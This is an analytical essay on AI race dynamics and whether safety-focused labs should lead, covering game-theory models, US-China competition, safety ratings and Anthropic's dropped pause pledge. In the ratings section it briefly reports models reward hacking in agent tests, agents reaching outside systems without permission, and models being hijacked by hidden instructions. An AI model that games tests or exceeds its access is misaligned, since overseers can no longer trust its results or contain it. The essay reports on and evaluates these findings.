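*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development earns more in every round, but each unsafe round raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. The paper calculates earnings when each company makes the same choice in every round. Two safe companies earn 59 each. An unsafe company with a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids losing everything, while the rival earns 5.4. Two unsafe companies earn 68 each if they avoid that loss.

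When the maximum risk of disaster is 40 per cent, a company facing a safe rival has an expected payoff of 73 if it is unsafe and 59 if it is safe, so two safe companies would not stay safe. At 60 per cent, the payoff for being unsafe falls to about 49, so both companies stay safe as long as each expects the other to. But if its rival is already unsafe, a company still does better by being unsafe too, with an expected payoff of about 27 instead of 5.4. Between risks of about 52 and 92 per cent, it is stable for both companies to be safe or for both to be unsafe. The experiment's main finding, stated in the paper's title, bears on Microsoft's entry because a company that has to catch up is the most tempted to be unsafe.

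A high risk restrains the reckless company in this game because the risk falls on that company alone. A catastrophe that hit everyone would restrain it less. Simulated play also doesn't establish what real players would do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models adopted more extreme policies than people did in an extended version of the game.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, in which firms can observe and respond to each other, also covers firms that keep their newest AI models private for a while before releasing them. This makes pacing harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. When the risk of disaster is moderate, pacing holds only if the delay before release is short enough. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safer when they know less. But their teams choose only once, so a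 team can use what it learns about its rivals only to judge how much safety to give up. Firms that interact repeatedly can use it to detect cheating and respond, and their situation is closer to that of companies releasing a new model every few months.

Fudenberg and Koh also give an example of what a leader loses by slowing down when its rival won't. A leader with a small advantage slows until its rival catches up, then races again. It earns 0.3396 for every unit of its initial profit rate, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start. The model's leader would still race, since it cares only about profit, but a company that says it puts safety first could afford the difference. The figure depends on the numbers they chose, though, and real customers might leave faster.

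### The rival state

Amodei thinks a Chinese AI system would be a disaster even if it did exactly what its makers wanted, so his argument about China does not depend on Chinese developers being careless. In his January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described China as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and as the country most likely to overtake it. He wrote that its government was autocratic and ran a high-tech surveillance state, and that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me".

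Anthropic gave a fuller version in a May 2026 policy paper, arguing that the political systems in which developers create the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use everywhere. It hoped that democracies could secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party.

Someone who shares this fear could still challenge the argument on two points. First, Amodei grants that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression. Other countries are in danger only if that government would also use AI against them, so the argument depends on China's aims abroad as well as its politics at home. Second, in the January essay he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they run large data centres and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of people. He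 called this "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. The fear of concentrated power therefore also raises the question of what Anthropic would do with it.

The argument also supports an American lead more directly than it supports any one American company. In June, OpenAI's best model was a point behind Anthropic's, so if Anthropic had left, the gap between the leading American and Chinese models would have barely changed. Its exit would help China only if it slowed the other American companies or sent researchers and computing abroad, and American export controls would limit that movement. The result would be different if every safety-minded American developer left together, but no single company makes that choice.

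### How far behind China is

China is far behind in hardware. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, reaches only 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier, partly because they smuggle chips and rent American computing through data centres in other countries. The gap in models is therefore much smaller than the gap in chips, and it might grow if governments enforced export controls better.

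Lifland wrote in December that the American lead was nowhere near "many years". Anthropic hopes for a commanding lead by 2028, which suggests it does not think the current lead is commanding. The size of the lead also matters less for some purposes, such as preventing the misuse of open-weight models. Chinese developers release capable ones, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, and an American company cannot prevent their misuse by staying ahead.

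A small gap between American and Chinese AI doesn't show that the Chinese government is racing towards superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear to be doing so. It points out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American-linked actors had created and promoted the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance almost entirely by themselves. It also notes that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that gain from it. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

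This evidence covers only public behaviour, so it can't rule out a secret programme. But it shifts the burden of proof to those who say China is racing. If China is mainly trying to build useful products and keep up, an American company that slowed down would lose less than Amodei fears. Rendall and colleagues also warn that believing in a race could start one, because China might feel forced to join.

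### Why a race between states might defeat itself

The most direct attack on the rival-state argument accepts its assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that racing is extremely dangerous if the two beliefs that make it look necessary are true. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and put their survival first.

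The first danger is war, because a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the other side's data centres or chip factories. Amodei gave rivals grounds for worry when he wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman argue that the racing country could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the rival would not be racing and there would be no reason to race against it. The racing country might hide its project, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Espionage could also let the rival keep pace by stealing the models, but a rival that couldn't steal them would have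 more reason to attack.

The assumption that AI could give one country a decisive advantage also implies a danger of losing control. Gradual improvement would give other countries time to respond, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, perhaps from AI systems improving their successors. Researchers would then have the least time to make a system controllable. If the system could defeat every army in the world, the country that lost control of it would be helpless. Even if the country kept control, whoever ran the project would have the same advantage over their own government and citizens, and could use it to destroy the democracy the race was meant to protect.

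Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. If their table is read to fit this definition, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

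These numbers determine how much trust is needed. Let *q* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is more than one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be more than one in two. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, no amount of trust would be enough, because the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement with Anthropic is therefore about how good winning would be. Somebody who expects a careful winner to keep control, avoid war and remain democratic will rate it highly. It is also partly about whose interests count, since a leader might gain from winning a race that left most of the country's citizens worse off.

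In an example from the same paper, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it regards as equally bad. A government that puts national survival first would then build. It would stop if an agreement or some other show of restraint cut the chance that China would build to 5 per cent. The argument for racing depends on the chance of replacement being high and fixed, but Katzke and Futerman think governments can change it.

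*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion, that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The philosopher Leonard Dung contributed to this paper, to the paper with Rendall and to *Against racing to AGI*, so the three are not wholly independent. The argument for a moratorium also depends on governments taking superintelligence seriously. Rendall and his co-authors think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes both a preventive attack and restraint less likely.

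### A lead too short to spend

Supporters of an American lead reply that a country in front can be more careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it by doing extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support, because in its model the leader's safety rises with its lead. But a team that is behind in the model can respond only by cutting its own safety, while a real country can also steal, sabotage or attack.

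Rendall and his co-authors doubt the plan for other reasons. It assumes that China would not attack first and would accept an American safety regime afterwards, and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned. That judgement may be a little harsh now that the White House has endorsed outside evaluators in the September accord, though the accord is voluntary.

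Lifland objects that the United States' lead over China isn't long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are not within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Without an agreement with China, the United States would use up its lead before then. He reads Amodei as implying that slowing down at home would be nearly enough, though he acknowledges Amodei never says so. Amodei did write in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

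Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones. At the earlier rate, using the whole lead for safety work would reduce risk by 2.5 points. Anthropic could not do this alone. If it stopped for six months while OpenAI continued, OpenAI would take the lead within weeks and powerful AI would arrive at nearly the same time. Only a law or agreement that binds every American company could put the six months to use. This is consistent with Amodei's proposal for limits across the industry, but it means that Anthropic's own place at the front provides much less time for safety work than the national lead does.

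Lifland takes the rival-state argument seriously. He would pause AI research soon and try hard to reach a deal, but if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. He disagrees with Amodei about how soon to conclude that a deal is impossible.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The U.S. calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement. Amodei welcomed the reporting channel in his November essay. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

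Chinese observers may not take the two halves of that position as he intends. A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai notes that a meaningful slowdown would need both countries to take part, but it describes Anthropic's safety narrative as a way of strengthening the company's market position. The hotline does not resolve this mistrust, because it lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong but doesn't let either check how fast the other's laboratories are advancing.

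## Does a careful developer stay careful?

The argument for a safety-minded company leading holds only if that company is safer than the one that would replace it, both now and later, when it builds far more dangerous systems. Independent ratings offer some evidence about the present. The most useful evidence about the future is how a company acted when a precaution became expensive, and Anthropic has a longer record of such choices than Microsoft.

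### How the companies compare now

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. The institute still listed it as the current edition in early December. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards, each choosing how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

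In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, and no other company scored above 1.32. The table compares Anthropic's grades with OpenAI's and with its own from the previous edition (2025).

| Area | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | C+ |
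| Current harms | C+ | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B- | B | C |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ | B- |
| Overall score | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.28 |

Anthropic's overall score barely changed in seven months. Its safety framework earned a better grade even though the company had meanwhile dropped a pledge to pause. The institute urged it to reverse that change.

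The care premise depends most on the gap between Anthropic and its closest rivals, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic is about one step ahead of OpenAI on the grading scale and two letter grades ahead of Elon Musk's xAI. Nobody knows how to turn such grades into a chance of catastrophe. If the step between Anthropic and OpenAI lowered the risk by 2 points, and Anthropic had a 20 per cent chance of being first, the expected reduction would be only 0.4 points, compared with 3 in the earlier example.

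The institute assumes that companies' official reports are true because it cannot check most of what they say about themselves. It also cannot judge how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that relies on the responsible-incumbent argument is unlikely to endorse that call. A high grade for safety practices also does not mean that a company can contain its models, since agents from several laboratories, including Anthropic, reached outside systems without permission in 2026.

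*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looks only at what companies promise. It scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice in the AI industry on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that the study rated. The study also took each document at face value, although it notes that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation its framework had promised.

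Anthropic compares less well in tests of the models themselves. In December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Google's newest models were the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions, followed closely by Anthropic's. These tests cover everyday failures more than catastrophic ones, but they suggest that Anthropic's closest rivals can match or beat it on some kinds of safety.

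### Did Anthropic promise not to lead?

Anthropic's critics say it broke an early promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic, understood it to have such a policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that left the same impression. On that account, Anthropic would train models at the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to go further.

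Anthropic's early releases fit this description. Its second Claude model was still weaker than GPT-4, and the company wrote in 2023 that it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said surpassed the best models then available. Later releases have often done the same.

Some Anthropic employees have replied that holding back was never an explicit commitment, only the company's priority at the time. The critics' evidence is mostly people's memories of private conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether Amodei broke a promise, spoke imprecisely, or was misunderstood.

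The end of Anthropic's restraint matters more for the care premise. A policy of releasing only second-best models would have let Anthropic study dangerous systems while giving its rivals less reason to hurry. In the earlier calculation, this would keep most of the benefit of *i* with a smaller *d*. Anthropic had kept the first Claude private, which let ChatGPT reach the public first, but by 2024 it was able to lead, and it did. Critics say it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

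### The pledge to pause

Anthropic did make a different commitment in writing, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the commitment as covering deployment as well as development.

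In a post reviewing its record, Anthropic (2026) says that having to meet the policy's ASL-3 standard led it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It brought ASL-3 into force in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. Although this is Anthropic's own assessment, it is good evidence that a written rule can make a company more careful when the company can afford to follow it.

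Even before 2026, some companies had weakened their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become vaguer or weaker without clear justification, and warned that this makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Critics accuse Anthropic of quietly dropping smaller promises, including one to define the next level of safeguards before training models at the current level.

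Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also adopted some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

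What Anthropic recommends for developers differs most from what it plans to do itself when the systems are most powerful. For AI that could do the work of a large, top-tier research team, it recommends that a developer make a strong case that even malicious insiders could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe, which would require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to keep and analyse central records of its critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and publish the results with outside review. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

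Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem, the term Suleyman also used. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so a company that paused while others carried on might leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. The company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

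Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

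### The argument against a safeguard

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge is the responsible-incumbent argument, applied to pausing instead of quitting. The claim that less careful developers would set the pace is the replacement premise, and the claim that a paused company could no longer do safety research is the influence premise. Anthropic first used this reasoning to explain why it should build frontier models, then used it in 2026 to explain why it could not promise to stop building them when its safeguards fell behind.

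The argument is that a safety-minded company belongs at the frontier because it is careful. That premise is weaker if the company has to drop any precaution that threatens its place there, because competition then limits how careful it can be.

Suppose a company's next model carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and a rival's carries 30. A pause would cut the company's figure to 20, but it would also halve the company's chance of being first, from 20 per cent to 10. Without the pause, the company's chance of being first lowers the overall risk by 0.2 × 5, or 1 percentage point, compared with a certain win for the rival. With the pause, the reduction is 0.1 × 10, which is also 1 point. If the pause reduced the company's chance of being first any further, or improved the model's safety any less, the company would do better by this reasoning not to pause. Pausing would also reduce the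 company's influence, if influence depends on being in front. The main argument for pausing is that it might let rivals slow down as well.

Slashdot reports that the new policy commits Anthropic to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. Such a standard protects the public only as well as the competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure risk relative to one another could weaken their standards together. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some had made them conditional on what competitors did. One of its reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments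 put a durable alternative in place.

Karnofsky defended the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that the policy could easily give the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". Because the pledge was always weaker than that, Anthropic did not break its own rules, but the pledge was never strong evidence that the company would stay careful.

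The timing can count for or against Anthropic. The company said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while reckless rivals carried on. It therefore announced the change openly and in advance, rather than keeping the pledge and breaking it in a crisis. It also rejected the easier option of defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could always comply. But the pledge mattered only in the kind of situation Anthropic feared, and the company withdrew it before one arose.

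Anthropic replaced the pledge with more disclosure. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it publicly grades itself. Mowshowitz says that such reports often contain facts that are embarrassing for the companies or very alarming, so they are more than publicity. They make it easier to notice when a company becomes less careful, but they don't prevent it. Anthropic has also revised the policy often. The version list in the July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four updates in less than five months after version 3.0, compared with three in the first 29 months. Frequent revision can be a sign that a company takes its framework seriously, as Karnofsky has argued, but it also makes any particular commitment less dependable.

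Anthropic now says that its strongest recommendations need rules for everyone, so its lobbying has become a test of its care. Amodei has called for laws that let the government block dangerous models. But according to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October 2026 on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, a court could stop a model only at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the model was about to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure over 50 people. The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy lead said that the company would revise the part about state rules. Amodei's November essay said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

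### Delays that cost something

There is also evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead to be careful. In the spring of 2026, its model Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Amodei wrote on X that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The typical leader on Epoch's index stays in front for only about seven weeks, so this would have been an unusually large sacrifice.

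Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. Criminals could have used Mythos to attack thousands of organisations, and the company would have faced much of the blame. In June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds. Because caution also served Anthropic's interests, the episode is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the two conflicted. Its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model is a clearer case. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost the contract because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, although reviewers for the institute's index criticised it for other military work.

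In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that the company also planned to move more than 100 engineers to safety work and to replace outside software with its own to make its models harder to steal. On the same day, OpenAI said that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. If Anthropic prompted OpenAI's decision, that is a small success for the race to the top, but the two companies may have acted for the same reasons.

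Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the delay. They did not see the original date and will not see pretraining start, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in October, among the risk factors in its share prospectus. It told investors that it had put off pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the model against theft, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

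The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements in one. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic postponed something. According to the newsletter, the prospectus gave theft as the reason, while Amodei's essay added alignment. Protecting a model from theft makes the world safer, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so Anthropic might have delayed for that reason even if it had no interest in safety. The newsletter adds that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

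The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones is harder to verify, because it exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Better methods for inspecting or controlling a model can also help researchers improve it, so some projects could plausibly count as either exempt or restricted. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei does not promise to publish a log of which research used the new model, although he suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge the difficult cases. He also wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which is at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait.

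Outside evaluators could check both measures if the company gave them the records. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October, but when it reported on the pace of development, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Until auditors can publish their findings, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account of how closely it follows its rules.

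### Microsoft's short record

There is much less evidence about Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute did not grade it, because its index mainly covers companies with the most capable models. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025), who ran the tracking site AI Lab Watch, gave Microsoft 0 per cent for sharing information about risks and 1 per cent for planning for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic scored 35 and 14 per cent. But Microsoft had not yet formed its superintelligence team, so the scores are weak evidence of how that team works.

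METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Microsoft's written framework among nine that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company promises extra precautions. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft's framework a score of 18 per cent, the median. It tied for the lowest score on identifying risks, at 7 per cent, but had the third-highest on reducing them, at 28 per cent, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

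The companies most likely to gain if Microsoft left are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all three scored higher overall. Google was ahead by only 2 points, and Microsoft did much better than Google on governance. A company may also have good practices that its short or vague document doesn't describe. Even so, neither of these ratings supports the claim that Microsoft is more careful than the developers that would replace it.

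No rating can show how Microsoft would behave under pressure, because it has hardly faced any. Its models trail the frontier, so it has had little occasion to make a choice like Anthropic's over Mythos. Suleyman's promise to stop is a year old, and the company's code of conduct is meant for models it has not yet built. Microsoft has large profits from other products, so it could afford a delay more easily than Anthropic. But it has to catch up, and the experiment described earlier suggests that a company that is behind is the most tempted to cut corners. The first real evidence will come when Microsoft has a model ready to sell that its safety staff want to hold back.

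## Are leading and leaving the only choices?

Anthropic's "calculated bet", quoted by the legal and security publication Lawfare, presents only two options for safety-focused laboratories, to stay at the frontier or to "cede that ground", which makes leaving look irresponsible. A company can also stay a few months behind the leaders, study models that others train, step aside for a safer rival, compete under a public condition for stopping, or compete while pressing for limits that bind everyone. The premise that no other course would do better is true only if leading is better than each of these options and any combination of them.

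### Staying slightly behind

A company could instead follow the leaders, training models a few months behind the best and releasing nothing much better than what customers could already buy, as Anthropic did until March 2024. Most of the argument for taking part would still hold. Powerful AI would be coming anyway, and the company would keep most of its staff and customers, so a careless developer would gain little from the company's restraint. The company's mistakes would also matter less, because its models would rarely be the first of their kind. But it is unclear whether a follower could do the same research and have the same influence as a leader.

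In research, a follower mainly loses time. If a new kind of dangerous behaviour appears first in the leading models, a company three months behind will find it in its own models three months later, perhaps after the leader has started selling the system. The delay would usually be short. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article. Evaluators working inside the leading company could shorten the delay further.

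The earlier calculation can be used to estimate roughly how much less a company would lower the risk by following. A company trying to lead had a 20 per cent chance of being first and 2 points of influence on rivals, which together lowered the risk by 4.6 points before counting the risk it added by competing. Suppose a company content to follow has a 5 per cent chance of being first and 1.5 points of influence. It lowers the risk by 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 1.5, or about 2.2 points. Leading is then better only if it adds less than about 2.4 points more risk than following does. At the illustrative rate of 10 points for two years, a leader would reach that limit by bringing critical models forward by almost six months more than a follower would.

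Of those 2.4 points, 2.25 come from the leader's better chance of being first, and less than 0.2 from its extra influence. Amodei says that the race to the top is not about finishing first, but on these numbers a company that agreed with him would have very little reason to prefer leading. The margin also depends on the care premise. If the company's AI carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 15, leading would be worth only 0.9 points more than following.

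People who favour leading reply that talent, revenue and attention go to the leaders. OpenAI took this view in its 2018 charter, writing that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. A follower with less revenue can buy less computing, so it might slip from slightly behind to far behind and lose its research access. But Anthropic recruited strong researchers and raised money for three years before any of its models led. One critic on an online forum guessed that a model 25 per cent worse than the best would not be much less profitable, but nobody has tested this.

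The reply becomes stronger if AI speeds up AI research. Epoch's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a company three months behind the leader trails by about 4 points. If progress became three times as fast, the same delay would put it about 11 points behind, and customers would be more likely to notice. The leader's better model would also help build its successor, which could lengthen the delay beyond three months. Staying slightly behind may therefore be possible only while progress is fairly steady.

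### Studying models that others train

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of the four trains frontier models. They have a secure workspace on site, and OpenAI has set out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

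A research group that doesn't build frontier models adds almost nothing to the race, so it makes the world safer even if its influence is small. Suppose that leading lowers the risk by 4.6 percentage points but speeding up the field raises it by 3, for a net reduction of 1.6. A research group would do as much good if it lowered the risk from whichever developer came first by 1.6 points. It would also have less reason to hope for reassuring results, because it would have no model to sell.

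A group that studies other companies' models cannot hold back a dangerous model, build its findings into a product, or see what its host refuses to show. This autumn, for example, Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Such a group also needs somebody else to pay for its computing. Anthropic could hardly become one while owing hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, but individual researchers could join one. Microsoft could do much of the same work on OpenAI's models, to which it already has rights.

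### Stepping aside for a safer rival

OpenAI once made a more drastic promise in its charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it, because it worried about a late race towards AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI later listed the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

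The responsible-incumbent argument seems to call for such a clause. A company that competes only because nobody safer would lead loses its reason to compete once somebody safer does. Joining the rival also determines where the company's staff go. In the earlier *Racing to the Precipice* example, three teams with capabilities of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.0 faced a 90 per cent chance of disaster. If the second team joins the leader, the lead over the remaining rival grows to at least 0.5 and the chance falls to 50 per cent or less. If the second team closes and its staff raise the third team's capability to 1.35, the chance is still 85 per cent.

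It is unclear how much the promise still counts. The clause was on OpenAI's website, unchanged, on 24 June 2026. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a campaign group's comparison of the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, lists it as kept along with the rest of the charter. But in April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) reported. In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named those five principles, not the charter, as the guide to its work. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's *Our principles* is an expectation that the company will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", which means OpenAI would continue its own work afterwards rather than step aside.

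Even if OpenAI still means it, the clause might never apply. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that powerful AI was likely if current trends held for another year or two, so by his forecast Anthropic might meet the two-year trigger. But the clause covers only a project that gets close "before we do", and OpenAI could say that it is just as close. OpenAI also decides which rivals are safety-conscious, and if it believes it is the most careful company, it will not find one that qualifies.

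### Conditions for stopping

A company that announces a condition for stopping keeps its models, revenue and influence until the condition is met. The value of the promise depends on what the condition covers. A condition about the company's own systems, such as Suleyman's rule against building what developers cannot align, can take effect whatever rivals do. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It did not know whether rivals were following comparable standards.

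A promise to slow down only if rivals do is much easier to keep without slowing down. If five companies each promise to slow once they are confident that the other four are slowing, all five can race indefinitely without breaking their word, because none sees the others slow. Confidence is also hard to reach. If a company thinks that each of its four rivals has an 80 per cent chance of slowing, and that they decide independently, the chance that all four slow is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of all four, it would have to be more than 97 per cent sure of each. The conditional commitments Anthropic has made since February have this weakness.

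The companies could avoid the problem by agreeing to slow down on a fixed date once all five had signed, instead of making each company's slowdown depend on what it saw the others do. None would then have to go first. They would still need a way to check one another and permission to make the agreement.

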